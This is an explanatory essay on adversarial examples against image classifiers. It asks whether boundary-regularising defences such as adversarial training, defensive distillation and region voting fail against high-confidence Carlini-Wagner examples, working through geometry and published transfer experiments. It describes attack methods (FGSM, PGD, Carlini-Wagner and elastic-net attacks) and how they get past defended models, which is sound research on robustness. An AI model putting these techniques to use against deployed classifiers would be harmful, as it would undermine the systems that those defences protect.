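# Boundary-regularising defences and high-confidence adversarial examples

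## Classifiers, confidence and the defences at issue

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually by too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns the wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and image they tried, they found a barely visible change that flipped the label.

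Researchers have since proposed many defences. One family, boundary regularisation, trains the classifier or polls it at several nearby points so that the border between labels lies further from real images or runs more smoothly. Critics object that this stops only the adversarial examples just over the border, and that an attacker who pushes further can still fool the classifier. "Further" could refer to the classifier's confidence in its mistake, the image's depth inside the wrong region, or its distance from the original, which are different quantities.

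### Logits, softmax and the boundary

A neural network classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. Write Z(x)_i for the logit of class i on input x. A last step, softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

F(x)_i = exp(Z(x)_i) / Σ_j exp(Z(x)_j)

People read F(x)_i as the probability that x belongs to class i, and the classifier returns the class with the largest value. Softmax preserves order, so this is also the class with the largest logit. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs where their logits are equal and no other logit is larger. The logit gap, which is the difference between the two logits, is zero there.

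A logit gap of g makes the leading class exp(g) times as probable as the other. With only two classes, a gap of 5 gives the leading class a probability of 99.3%, and a gap of 20 gives the other class a probability of about two billionths. Because probabilities barely change once the gap exceeds a few units, work on confident mistakes usually measures confidence in logits. But gaps on different networks are not necessarily comparable, because multiplying every logit in a network by ten makes every gap ten times larger without moving the decision boundary.

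### Two datasets and three ways to measure a change

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets of small images. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, got 99.4% accuracy on MNIST and 91.5% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary networks. They also warn against testing a defence on MNIST alone, because the security properties of MNIST seem to differ from those of CIFAR-10.

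An 8-bit image stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but many researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, and a single paper may use both. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and up to 8 on CIFAR-10. The 8 is on the 0-to-255 scale and equals about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the MNIST limit is nearly ten times larger. MNIST images can tolerate this because their pixels are close to binary, either ink or no ink. But the limit can't usefully exceed 0.5 because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker could then turn any image into uniform grey.

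Let δ be the change to the image, a list of n numbers (784 for MNIST, and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, which has three colour values per pixel). Its L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Its L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Root-mean-square distance is the L2 norm divided by √n, which is 28 for MNIST. Shifting every MNIST pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ of 0.1, an L2 of 2.8 and a root-mean-square of 0.1. Turning one pixel from black to white gives an L∞ of 1, an L2 of 1 and a root-mean-square of about 0.036.

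The distinction between root-mean-square distortion and L2 distortion matters when comparing papers. Szegedy and colleagues report an average minimum root-mean-square distortion of 0.058 for one small MNIST network, which is about 1.6 in L2. Carlini and Wagner (2016) call L2 "root-mean-square" in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but their formula does not divide by n, so their figures are plain L2.

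### Attacks that stop at the boundary and attacks that don't

A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. Szegedy and colleagues formulated this as minimising ‖δ‖₂ such that the classifier assigns x + δ a chosen wrong label and all pixels stay between 0 and 1. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates the network as linear around the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The search often converges to a point on the boundary, so DeepFool enlarges the total change by 2% to cross it. The overshoot, which is the distance in input space by which an adversarial example lies past the boundary, is therefore close to zero by design.

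Other attacks start from a perturbation limit ε and try to raise the network's training loss as much as possible within it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the image back inside the limit after each one. The usual score for a defence under such an attack is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

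Neither FGSM nor PGD stops when the label flips. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got a network to misclassify 89.4% of their FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. So even the first fast attack produced confident mistakes, although it was not designed specifically for high confidence. But its changes to the input were larger than DeepFool's, which averaged about a fifth the size of FGSM's in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' comparison.

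### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack lets the attacker choose the confidence directly. The attacker first picks a wrong class t. The L2 version of the attack then searches for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ )

The first term keeps x′ near the original. In the second, the inner maximum is the largest logit of any class other than t. Subtracting t's logit from it gives a difference that is positive while another class leads, zero on the boundary and negative once t leads. The outer maximum stops this value from falling below −κ, where κ is the confidence parameter. Once t leads by κ, a larger lead no longer lowers the objective, and only reducing the distance can improve it. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms, and a binary search finds a suitable value. Writing x′ as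 ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w keeps every pixel in range.

For example, an attacker might want a classifier with the classes 3, 8 and 5 to read an image of a 3 as an 8. If the logits for those classes start at 12, 4 and 1, the highest non-target logit exceeds the target logit by 12 − 4 = 8, so f = 8.

With κ = 0, the attack can stop at logits of 9, 9 and 2, where f reaches its minimum of 0. The image is then on the decision boundary, softmax gives classes 3 and 8 just under 50% each, and any small change that moves the image across the boundary completes the attack.

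With κ = 20 the floor is −20, and the same image is far from it. If the search reaches logits of 3, 23 and 5, the target leads the true class by 20 but leads the third class, now its strongest rival, by only 18. The term reaches its floor at, for instance, 3, 25 and 5, where the other two classes together have about two billionths of the probability.

In their 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner call adversarial examples generated with κ = 0 low-confidence. They call examples high-confidence as κ rises, but give no cut-off between the two.

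Logits are more practical than probabilities for the attack's objective because they change at a fairly steady rate between the original image and the nearest adversarial example. For an objective built on softmax outputs, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A search that follows these gradients gets almost no signal at the start and then far too much.

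κ sets only a logit gap. The attack returns the nearest image it can find with that gap. The image's distance past the boundary and its distance from the original both depend on how steeply the network's logits change.

### The defences

Adversarial training means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on each clean image with the loss on its FGSM version. In logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the worst change of size ε lowers the correct class's score by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The adversarial loss is the ordinary loss with the score reduced by that amount, so minimising it favours a boundary more than ε away from each image in L∞. On MNIST, this one-step training cut a deep network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.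 The network's average confidence on the examples it still got wrong was 81.4%.

Mądry and colleagues wrote the general problem as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's parameters, L for the loss, y for the correct label and S for the set of allowed changes, for example every δ whose L∞ norm is at most ε. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. One-step training approximates the inner maximum with FGSM, and multi-step training uses PGD. At small ε the two give nearly the same result, because the loss is close to linear over such short distances. At large ε, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to them and had no robustness to PGD.

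They want the boundary to pass between boxes that reach ε in every direction around each training image, rather than just between the images themselves. This calls for a more complicated boundary and, in their experiments, a considerably larger network. The formula has no term for overshoot. Its inner maximum is the worst loss anywhere in the box, which with the usual cross-entropy loss occurs where the true class gets the least probability. If training succeeded completely, the box would hold no adversarial examples, marginal or confident, but the formula gives no guarantee outside the box.

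Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same design. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) divide the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax, which spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The first network's softened outputs become the training labels for the second. At test time T returns to 1. Papernot and colleagues argue that training at a high T makes the output less sensitive to small changes in the input, and that the weights retain this effect after T drops. *Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant* (2023) reports that, across 10,000 test images, more gradients shrank to very small values as the temperature rose. The decision boundary should be smoother as a result, so that only a larger change to the input can cross it.

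That reasoning is incomplete because a softmax output is also flat wherever one logit leads by a wide margin, regardless of where the boundary is. Small gradients may therefore reflect gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients from the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner concluded in 2016 that distillation does not remove them.

A more direct approach penalises steepness during training. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. If a logit gap can change by at most K per unit of L2 distance, then an image whose gap is g lies at least g/K from the boundary. Penalties on gradients or Lipschitz constants should push the boundary outwards by lowering K. This works only if training keeps g up, because scaling down all the logits reduces g and K by the same factor and leaves the boundary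 where it was.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues mention an early defence of this type, a smoothness penalty that improved robustness. Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST results give some idea of how much such a penalty can reduce accuracy. They trained linear classifiers with a penalty on squared weights, which penalises steepness in a linear model. Raising its coefficient from 0.0001 to 1 increased the average minimum distortion from 0.062 to 0.14, but test error rose from 7.4% to 20%.

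Region voting changes how people use a trained network without changing the network itself. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, sample random points from a cube around the input, classify each one, and return the majority label. A parameter r sets the size of the cube. They call r the cube's length, but in their formula it is the most a pixel may move in either direction. They set r to the largest value that does not reduce accuracy on clean validation images.

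The idea of classifying an image by a vote over nearby points came from a test on one handwritten 0. Cao and Gong used three Carlini-Wagner attacks to turn it into each of the other nine digits, then drew 10,000 random points around each result with r = 0.3. For most of the adversarial images, the classifier still labelled a majority of the points as 0. Voting should therefore smooth the boundary by removing thin regions of wrong labels near real images. The obvious counterattack is to move the adversarial image further in the same direction until the whole neighbourhood is misclassified, and Cao and Gong tested that attack themselves.

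### What the attacker knows

A full-access (white-box) attack uses knowledge of the target's parameters and defence. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a substitute model and submits them to the target, relying on the two networks to make some of the same mistakes.

The number of adversarial examples that two networks share varies a lot. Szegedy and colleagues made minimum-distance examples on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and these fooled a network with layers of 200 units only 6.6% of the time. Examples made on the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Minimum-distance examples lie just past the boundary of the network they were made on, and a second network's boundary may well be slightly further on. Carlini and Wagner therefore proposed using high-confidence examples to test whether a defence blocks transfer.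 A defence that passes this test may still have adversarial examples of its own, which a full-access attack could find.

### The claim

In *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) identified a weakness of boundary regularisation in their own defence. The defence has one part that resembles adversarial training and another that rejects suspicious inputs. Transfer examples with κ = 40 got past the first part. Wang and colleagues explained that this part regularises the position of the decision boundary, which invalidates adversarial examples near it, but high-confidence examples are usually far from the boundary and so remain effective. An attacker therefore needs only to raise "the level of the perturbation or the adversarial confidence".

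"Far from the boundary" refers to overshoot, but Wang and colleagues varied κ, which is a logit gap. The "level of the perturbation" is a third quantity, the distance from the original image. Wang and colleagues' explanation holds only if a larger logit gap reliably puts an example further past the boundary.

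## What geometry predicts about examples far past a boundary

Wang and colleagues' explanation is a geometric argument with four premises:

1. The defence moves the decision boundary by a limited distance.
2. Minimum-distance examples have almost no overshoot, so a small move of the boundary puts them back on the correct side.
3. Raising κ increases overshoot.
4. An example whose overshoot exceeds the boundary's move stays on the wrong side.

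If all four hold, every such defence will fail at some value of κ. But the argument only applies to examples made against one boundary and submitted to another, as in a transfer attack. An attacker with full access to the defended network doesn't need overshoot. A minimum-distance attack can find the new boundary and stop just past it, so the defence only increases the distance the attacker has to move the input.

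### A linear example

Suppose the logit gap between two classes is linear in the image and its gradient has an L2 norm of 4. Moving the image by 1 along the gradient then changes the gap by 4, so an image at distance 1 from the boundary has a gap of 4 in favour of its true class.

With κ = 0, the Carlini-Wagner attack moves the image by 1.0 and stops at the boundary. With κ = 8, the attack must turn a gap of 4 in favour of the true class into a gap of 8 in favour of the wrong one. That change of 12 is three times the change needed at κ = 0, so the image moves 3.0 and overshoots the boundary by 2.0.

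If a defence moves the boundary 0.5 further from the original image without changing the slope, the κ = 0 example ends up 0.5 short of the new boundary, and the network labels it correctly. The κ = 8 example is still 1.5 past the boundary, where the wrong class leads by 6 and has a probability of 99.8%. Examples stay misclassified if they overshot the original boundary by more than 0.5, which corresponds to κ > 2.

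Halving every logit in the undefended network leaves the boundary where it was but lowers the gradient norm to 2. A κ of 8 now requires an overshoot of 4.0 and a total move of 5.0, and the break-even κ against the same defence falls to 1. To get the image that κ = 8 produced on the original network, an attacker must set κ = 4.

κ values, like logit gaps, are not comparable across networks. If a defence withstands examples with κ = 20, a reader can't infer from that alone how far past any boundary those examples were.

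*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* compares two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. To make the networks' confidence more comparable, the experimenters set each one's softmax temperature so that its median classification score on the test set was 0.95. They then changed one image of each digit until the network gave a chosen wrong label a probability of 0.95. The network with more weight decay required changes with larger L2 norms, although ten images per network is a small sample. Its test error was also slightly lower, at 1.2% against 1.6%.

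### What a logit gap guarantees about overshoot

The slope of a real network varies from place to place, so dividing κ by a single gradient norm doesn't give the overshoot. But the Lipschitz constant, which limits how close a correctly classified image can be to the boundary, does the same for an adversarial example. Let g(x) be the logit gap in favour of the wrong class, with Lipschitz constant K. For an example x′ made with confidence κ and any point b on the boundary,

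κ ≤ g(x′) − g(b) ≤ K‖x′ − b‖₂, so ‖x′ − b‖₂ ≥ κ/K.

The overshoot is at least κ/K. This holds in every direction from x′, not only along the line back to the original image.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved a version for correct predictions in which L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of logits. Their guaranteed distance is the gap divided by √2·L, because the difference between two logits can change up to √2 times as fast as the vector does. The proof also holds for wrong predictions. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a model that is confidently wrong at some point stays wrong throughout the guaranteed neighbourhood. The bound can therefore guarantee that small changes to a high-κ example won't correct the model's prediction.

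The guarantee is weak on a steep network. With K = 4, a κ of 8 guarantees an overshoot of at least 2.0, but with K = 400 it guarantees only 0.02. The steep network's probability for the wrong class could rise from 50% to 99.97% within that 0.02, so moving the boundary by 0.5 could correct the classification of a very confident example. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) similarly argues that training for a larger logit gap on real images does not necessarily put them further from the boundary if the model's output changes rapidly there.

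The actual overshoot may also be much larger than κ/K. K is the steepest slope anywhere, and computing it exactly for a large network is impractical. The usual substitute multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch its input, as though the worst cases of all layers coincided. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much accuracy this loses on a network trained without regularisation:

- Their computed bound on the Lipschitz constant was 39.9 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere.
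- That slope was 1.13 times the steepest slope they found near each image.
- The smallest adversarial change that DeepFool found was 1.82 times the distance that the nearby slope implied.

These factors multiply to make the guaranteed distance about 82 times too small. Most of the loss comes from computing K, although its factor of 39.9 may be an overestimate because a search can miss the steepest point. The measurements also start from ordinary images, and the slopes around adversarial images could differ.

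Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which avoid this problem by design because their score has a gradient norm of exactly 1 near the boundary. For two classes, the score there equals the distance to the boundary, so κ would directly specify the overshoot.

### How well gaps track distance in trained networks

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested whether images with larger logit gaps also lie farther from the decision boundary in ordinary robust networks. They used 32 adversarially trained models, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For each test image, they estimated the L∞ distance to the boundary with a minimum-distance attack and recorded the gap between the two largest logits.

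They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none. For 30 of the 32 models, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. At a τ of 0.75, the image with the larger gap is also further from the boundary in about seven out of eight pairs.

The other two models scored 0.28 and 0.43. A score of 0.28 means that the larger gap goes with the greater distance in only 64% of pairs. The models' training methods, by Ding and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, are both designed to maximise distance from the boundary in input space, a very direct form of boundary regularisation.

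A Lipschitz bound allows an image with a larger gap to be nearer the boundary than an image with a smaller gap. With K = 4, one image could have a gap of 4 at a distance of 1 from the boundary while another has a gap of 1 at a distance of 2, and both would satisfy the bound.

These results only indirectly support the premise that raising κ increases overshoot. Ngnawé and colleagues ranked ordinary test images and left specially crafted inputs to future work. All their models were adversarially trained, whereas an attacker may make transfer examples on an undefended network. The Lipschitz argument covers adversarial examples on any network with a finite K, but it guarantees only a minimum overshoot, which may be tiny.

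### How far a defence moves the boundary

Minimum-distance examples overshoot the boundary only slightly, almost by construction. Ngnawé and colleagues' attack examples had small logit gaps, as expected for points so near the boundary.

In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) measured an image's persistence, the largest level of Gaussian noise up to which a set share of noisy copies, usually 70%, keeps the image's label. On MNIST and ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs, adversarial examples had much lower persistence than natural images. If the boundary were flat, persistence at the 70% threshold would be about 1.9 times the image's distance from it. If the boundary is curved, persistence also depends on the width of the region that shares the image's label, so an adversarial example's low persistence could be due to a narrow region or a short distance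 past the boundary.

If the boundary is flat, more than half of the cube that region voting samples lies on the same side as its centre, so with enough samples the vote returns the centre's original label and the boundary does not move. Voting can correct an adversarial example only where the boundary curves enough for most of the cube to lie outside the wrong region. It can therefore fail on an example just past the boundary and may still correct one that lies further past a more curved boundary.

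Other defences are designed more directly to increase distance. *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020) describes the goal as pushing the boundary away from correctly classified training images, which increases the average distance to an adversarial example. The critics' argument holds only if that increase is small.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how far the decision boundary shifts from one network to another on MNIST. They took the adversarial direction from an undefended network, moved each test image along it in steps of 0.05 in L2, and recorded where each network's label changed. The undefended network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the test image. Along the same direction, its boundary was on average 0.32 from that of another undefended network and 0.63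 from that of an adversarially trained one.

On these averages, a change of norm 2.27 would be enough to cross both boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues used changes of norm 5 in their attack, which overshoot the first boundary by 3.36, about five times the distance between the two boundaries. They concluded that adversarial training didn't move the boundary far enough to stop transfer.

This is the best direct support for the critics' picture, but it is narrow. The average is 0.63, but the boundaries may still be much further apart for some images. Tramèr and colleagues refer to Goodfellow and colleagues' version of adversarial training, so the result may not carry over to the multi-step training of Mądry and colleagues. A norm of 5 is also a large change to an MNIST image, equivalent to shifting every pixel by 0.18.

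### Mirror images and tilted boundaries

A defence may rotate the boundary as well as shift it. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that rotation is central to the problem. In their account, real images occupy a thin part of the space of possible images, and a boundary can separate the classes well there but still be tilted so that it lies close to the images in directions along which they hardly vary.

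They compare two points for each image. Let c be the unit vector perpendicular to a flat boundary and d(x) the signed distance of image x from it. Then

projected image: p = x − d(x)c, mirror image: m = x − 2d(x)c.

The projected image is on the boundary, where a minimum-distance attack stops. The mirror image is as far past the boundary as the original is from it, and the classifier is as confident in the wrong label as it was in the right one. In the linear example, the original image has a gap of 4, so κ = 4 produces its mirror image, at a distance of 2.0. Matching κ to the original image's gap is a less arbitrary way to choose it. *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (2018) applies the same idea to neural networks by setting the attack's target confidence to the model's confidence on the original image.

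Reflecting an image across a classifier's boundary doesn't always produce an adversarial example. In one of Tanay and Griffin's toy problems, the left half of every image is noise and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise. If an attacker moves a black-sided image towards its mirror image, the right half is grey at the boundary and white at the mirror image. The classifier is then correct to change its label, because the image now belongs to the other class. Tanay and Griffin say that a linear boundary has no adversarial examples only if reflection across it turns each class into the other.

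They measure how far a boundary falls short of this as

s = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ ),

where i and j are the average images of the two classes and m(i) is the mirror image of i. The value is 0 if the mirror of one average is the other average, and approaches 90° as the mirror image approaches the original. If the boundary passes near the midpoint between the averages, s is approximately the boundary's tilt, the angle between c and the line joining the averages.

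A boundary can tilt a long way without losing much accuracy. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of the data.

Removing such a tilt can move the boundary much farther away along the attacker's path. Suppose that the class averages are 10 apart and the boundary passes through the midpoint with a tilt of 81°. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* gives the average distance to the boundary as half the separation times the cosine of the tilt, or 0.78 here. A change of 5 along c would therefore end 4.22 past the boundary. If a defence removes the tilt, the boundary is 5 from each average. The attacker's direction is nearly parallel to this new boundary, so the same change of 5 moves only 0.78 towards it.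 Reaching it along c would take a change of 32, which is more than the 28 separating an all-black MNIST image from an all-white one.

The fourth premise holds by definition if the boundary's shift is measured along the attacker's path, since an example past the new boundary is on the wrong side of it. But the first premise is then much less secure, because a defence that removes a strong tilt may shift the boundary by far more than the boundary's distance from the data suggests, and defeat examples with a large κ.

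*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes tilt along low-variance directions. Tramèr and colleagues measured along the attacker's path and found an average separation of only 0.63, which is hard to reconcile with a large effect of this kind. Stronger training might straighten the boundary more. In either case, an attacker who can compute a new direction on the defended network avoids the problem and in this example needs a change of just over 5.

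### Boundary thickness

The distance to the boundary determines how large a perturbation an attacker needs to cause any mistake. A confident mistake requires a larger perturbation, and how much larger depends on how quickly the probabilities change around the boundary. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, define boundary thickness to measure this.

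They draw a line between a training image x_r, which the model assigns to class i, and an adversarial version x_s, which it assigns to class j. Let g be the softmax probability of i minus that of j. Thickness is the average length of the part of the line where g is between two chosen levels, α and β:

Θ = E[ ‖x_r − x_s‖₂ · ∫₀¹ 1{α < g(x(t)) < β} dt ], where x(t) = t·x_r + (1 − t)·x_s.

The term in braces is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and E averages over pairs of images. If α = 0, β = 1 and x_s is the nearest point on the boundary with any other class, this length is the distance from the image to that boundary. The usual input margin is the smallest such distance over the dataset.

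For a two-class linear classifier, thickness is the difference in logit gap between the two levels, divided by the gradient norm. The levels α = 0 and β = 0.75 correspond to logit gaps of 0 and ln 7 (about 1.95), so the linear example has a thickness of 0.49. Halving the logits doubles the thickness to 0.97 without moving the boundary.

A thicker boundary forces an attacker to change an input more to reach the same confidence, which the critics' argument leaves out. A defence could therefore move high-confidence adversarial examples further away while leaving the nearest misclassified example at the same distance. But some of that protection may be only a change of scale. If a defence halves the logits, for example, the attacker can choose a smaller κ and get the same images as before.

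Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that thickness is more than an effect of scale. On CIFAR-10, mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with blended labels, gave thicker boundaries than weight decay, which in turn gave thicker boundaries than training without it. Robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions followed the same order. In adversarially trained networks, thicker boundaries went with higher robust accuracy and a smaller drop from training to test images. The input margin didn't distinguish networks with large drops from those with small ones.

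These results are only loosely relevant to high-confidence attacks. Yang and colleagues set α = 0 and β = 0.75 for their main measurements, which covers the side of the boundary where the original class still leads. High-confidence examples lie on the other side, and a nonlinear network may not be equally steep on both sides. A gap of about 2 is also far below the κ of 40 in Wang and colleagues' transfer test.

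### Adversarial training and the whole ball

The main objection to the critics' argument is that adversarial training targets every adversarial example within ε of each training image, not just those near the decision boundary. People call the set of images within ε the ε-ball, although under the L∞ norm it is a box.

In the linear example, suppose the defender trains against L2 changes of up to 3.0. The loss in that ball is largest at a distance of 3.0 in the direction of the wrong class, where the wrong class leads by 8. The Carlini-Wagner attack produces this same image with κ = 8. Adversarial training would train the network on this image with its correct label. To succeed, it would have to move the boundary by at least 2.0 rather than 0.5, which would also correct the marginal mistake.

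Whether an example is inside the ball depends on its distance from the original image. On the network with halved logits, κ = 8 produces an example 5.0 away, and training with ε = 3.0 does not protect against it. The critics' argument therefore applies only to examples outside the ball, or to those inside it where training has not fully succeeded.

Brau and colleagues note that the training attack only approximates the worst image in the ball, so training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss and can't guarantee that the ball is free of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) warns that adversarial training tends to overfit to the attack it uses and may produce gradient masking rather than move the boundary, though training on examples from several models largely overcomes the masking. Even when the balls around training images are clear,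 those around new images may not be, and benchmarks with a fixed perturbation limit measure how often they are.

The geometry also depends on the choice of norm. Mądry and colleagues trained on L∞ boxes, while the usual high-κ attack minimises the L2 norm. On MNIST, a change with an L2 norm of 3, spread evenly, alters each pixel by about 0.11 and stays well inside the ε = 0.3 box. Turning nine pixels from black to white also gives an L2 norm of 3, but puts the image far outside the box.

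The corners of the MNIST box are 8.4 from its centre in L2, but this distance overstates the box's protection against L2 attacks. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, compared Mądry and colleagues' accuracy curves for the two norms and estimated that the networks achieved roughly 10% of the maximum L2 robustness their boxes could provide, or about 0.8 on MNIST. An L2 attacker may therefore leave the protected region after a fairly small change, whether or not κ is large.

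Galloway and colleagues cite earlier findings that accuracy falls rapidly once changes to an image go slightly past the limit used in training. They also started from random noise and adjusted it to raise the probability of a chosen class. For every class, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks assigned the resulting images to that class with 100% confidence, although most of the images didn't resemble it. So confident mistakes still exist far from the data after adversarial training. Because the search began with noise, it doesn't show how far an attacker would have to move a real image to reach one.

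## Transfer experiments on defended models

If adversarial examples get past a defence because of overshoot, then raising κ when generating them on an undefended network should make more of them succeed against a defended one. Experimenters can test this with transfer attacks at several values of κ. A higher success rate isn't enough to show that overshoot is the cause, because raising κ also moves the image further from the original.

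### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner first tested transfer without a defence. They trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, generated adversarial examples on one with κ from 0 to 40, and submitted them to the other. The share that transferred rose linearly up to κ = 20 and then stayed near 100%. They then replaced the second network with one trained by defensive distillation at a temperature of 100, and transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40.

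Distillation made transfer harder, but higher-confidence examples overcame this. That fits the geometric argument, though Carlini and Wagner didn't report how far the images moved at each κ in this experiment. Raising κ by 20 could have worked through greater overshoot or through a larger change to the image.

Carlini and Wagner set κ on the ordinary network, which also matters because distillation makes a network's logits much larger. They found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one, a ratio of 83. Relative to the other logits, a gap of 40 on the distilled network is therefore only as large as a gap of about 0.5 on the ordinary one.

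Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, repeated the distillation test on MNIST with a new method, the elastic-net attack. It searches for an image x′ that minimises

c · f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

Here f is the Carlini-Wagner term that contains κ, ‖x′ − x‖₁ is the L1 norm of the change, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, and β sets the weight of the L1 norm. With β = 0, this is the Carlini-Wagner objective. After each gradient step, the elastic-net attack restores any pixel that has changed by β or less to its original value and shrinks every larger change by β. The attack therefore tends to change fewer pixels, but by larger amounts.

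At κ = 0, neither the elastic-net attack nor the Carlini-Wagner attack transferred well to the distilled network. The elastic-net attack's success rate reached nearly 99% at κ = 50, while the Carlini-Wagner attack's peaked at nearly 88% at κ = 40. Chen and colleagues counted an example as a success only if the distilled network put it in the class the attacker had chosen. This is stricter than counting every wrong label, and may partly explain why their Carlini-Wagner rate fell short of the 100% in the original experiment.

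Both attacks did worse when κ was too large. Chen and colleagues suggest that the search may then fail to find any image with the required gap, even on the undefended network. Wang and colleagues recorded such failures on their own undefended MNIST network, where targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded on all 100 images up to κ = 20, but on only 96 at κ = 30 and 90 at κ = 40. The decline in transfer at very high κ is therefore probably due to a shortage of examples, and isn't evidence that a defence starts working again.

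Chen and colleagues also tried an iterative version of FGSM, whose examples transferred less than 2% of the time at every setting. They attributed this to the method's lack of a confidence parameter. But they searched for the smallest ε that fooled the undefended network, so the resulting examples lay close to the boundary. An attacker could use the same method to push examples further past the boundary by choosing a larger ε.

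### One-step adversarial training with a second output

The defence that led Wang and colleagues to criticise boundary regularisation is closer to adversarial training. Their network has two outputs. The first returns the class of the image. For a clean image, the second should return that class's partner, which they chose as the class that an undefended network gave the lowest average probability on FGSM examples made from the original class. If the partner of 3 were 6, a clean image of a 3 should produce a 3 at the first output and a 6 at the second.

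They trained the network to minimise

0.4 · J(x, y) + 0.4 · J(x_adv, y) + 0.2 · J′

where J is the cross-entropy loss, y the correct class and x_adv an FGSM version of the clean image x. The first two terms are ordinary one-step adversarial training. J′ concerns the second output and averages two quantities: the loss for the partner class on the clean image, and the negative of that loss on the adversarial one. Minimising J′ teaches the second output to return the partner for clean images and to stop returning it for adversarial ones. The first output should therefore be steady near the data, and the second easily disturbed.

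For the transfer test, Wang and colleagues trained substitute models on the same images as the targets but with a different design. The substitutes correctly classified 99.4% of clean test images in MNIST and 78.6% in CIFAR-10. FGSM and the iterative attack used ε = 0.1, and the Carlini-Wagner attack used κ = 40. The other two attacks were DeepFool and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which repeatedly changes whichever pixels most affect the output. None of the attacks aimed at a particular wrong class. For each dataset, FGSM produced 10,000 examples and each other method produced 1,000.

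The table gives the target's accuracy on these examples, judged by its first output alone.

| Attack on the substitute | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, defended | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 34.3% | 96.2% | 61.6% | 68.6% |
| Iterative FGSM | 35.4% | 95.8% | 50.2% | 62.5% |
| DeepFool | 34.1% | 96.3% | 63.8% | 71.3% |
| JSMA | 40.8% | 91.3% | 11.7% | 52.7% |
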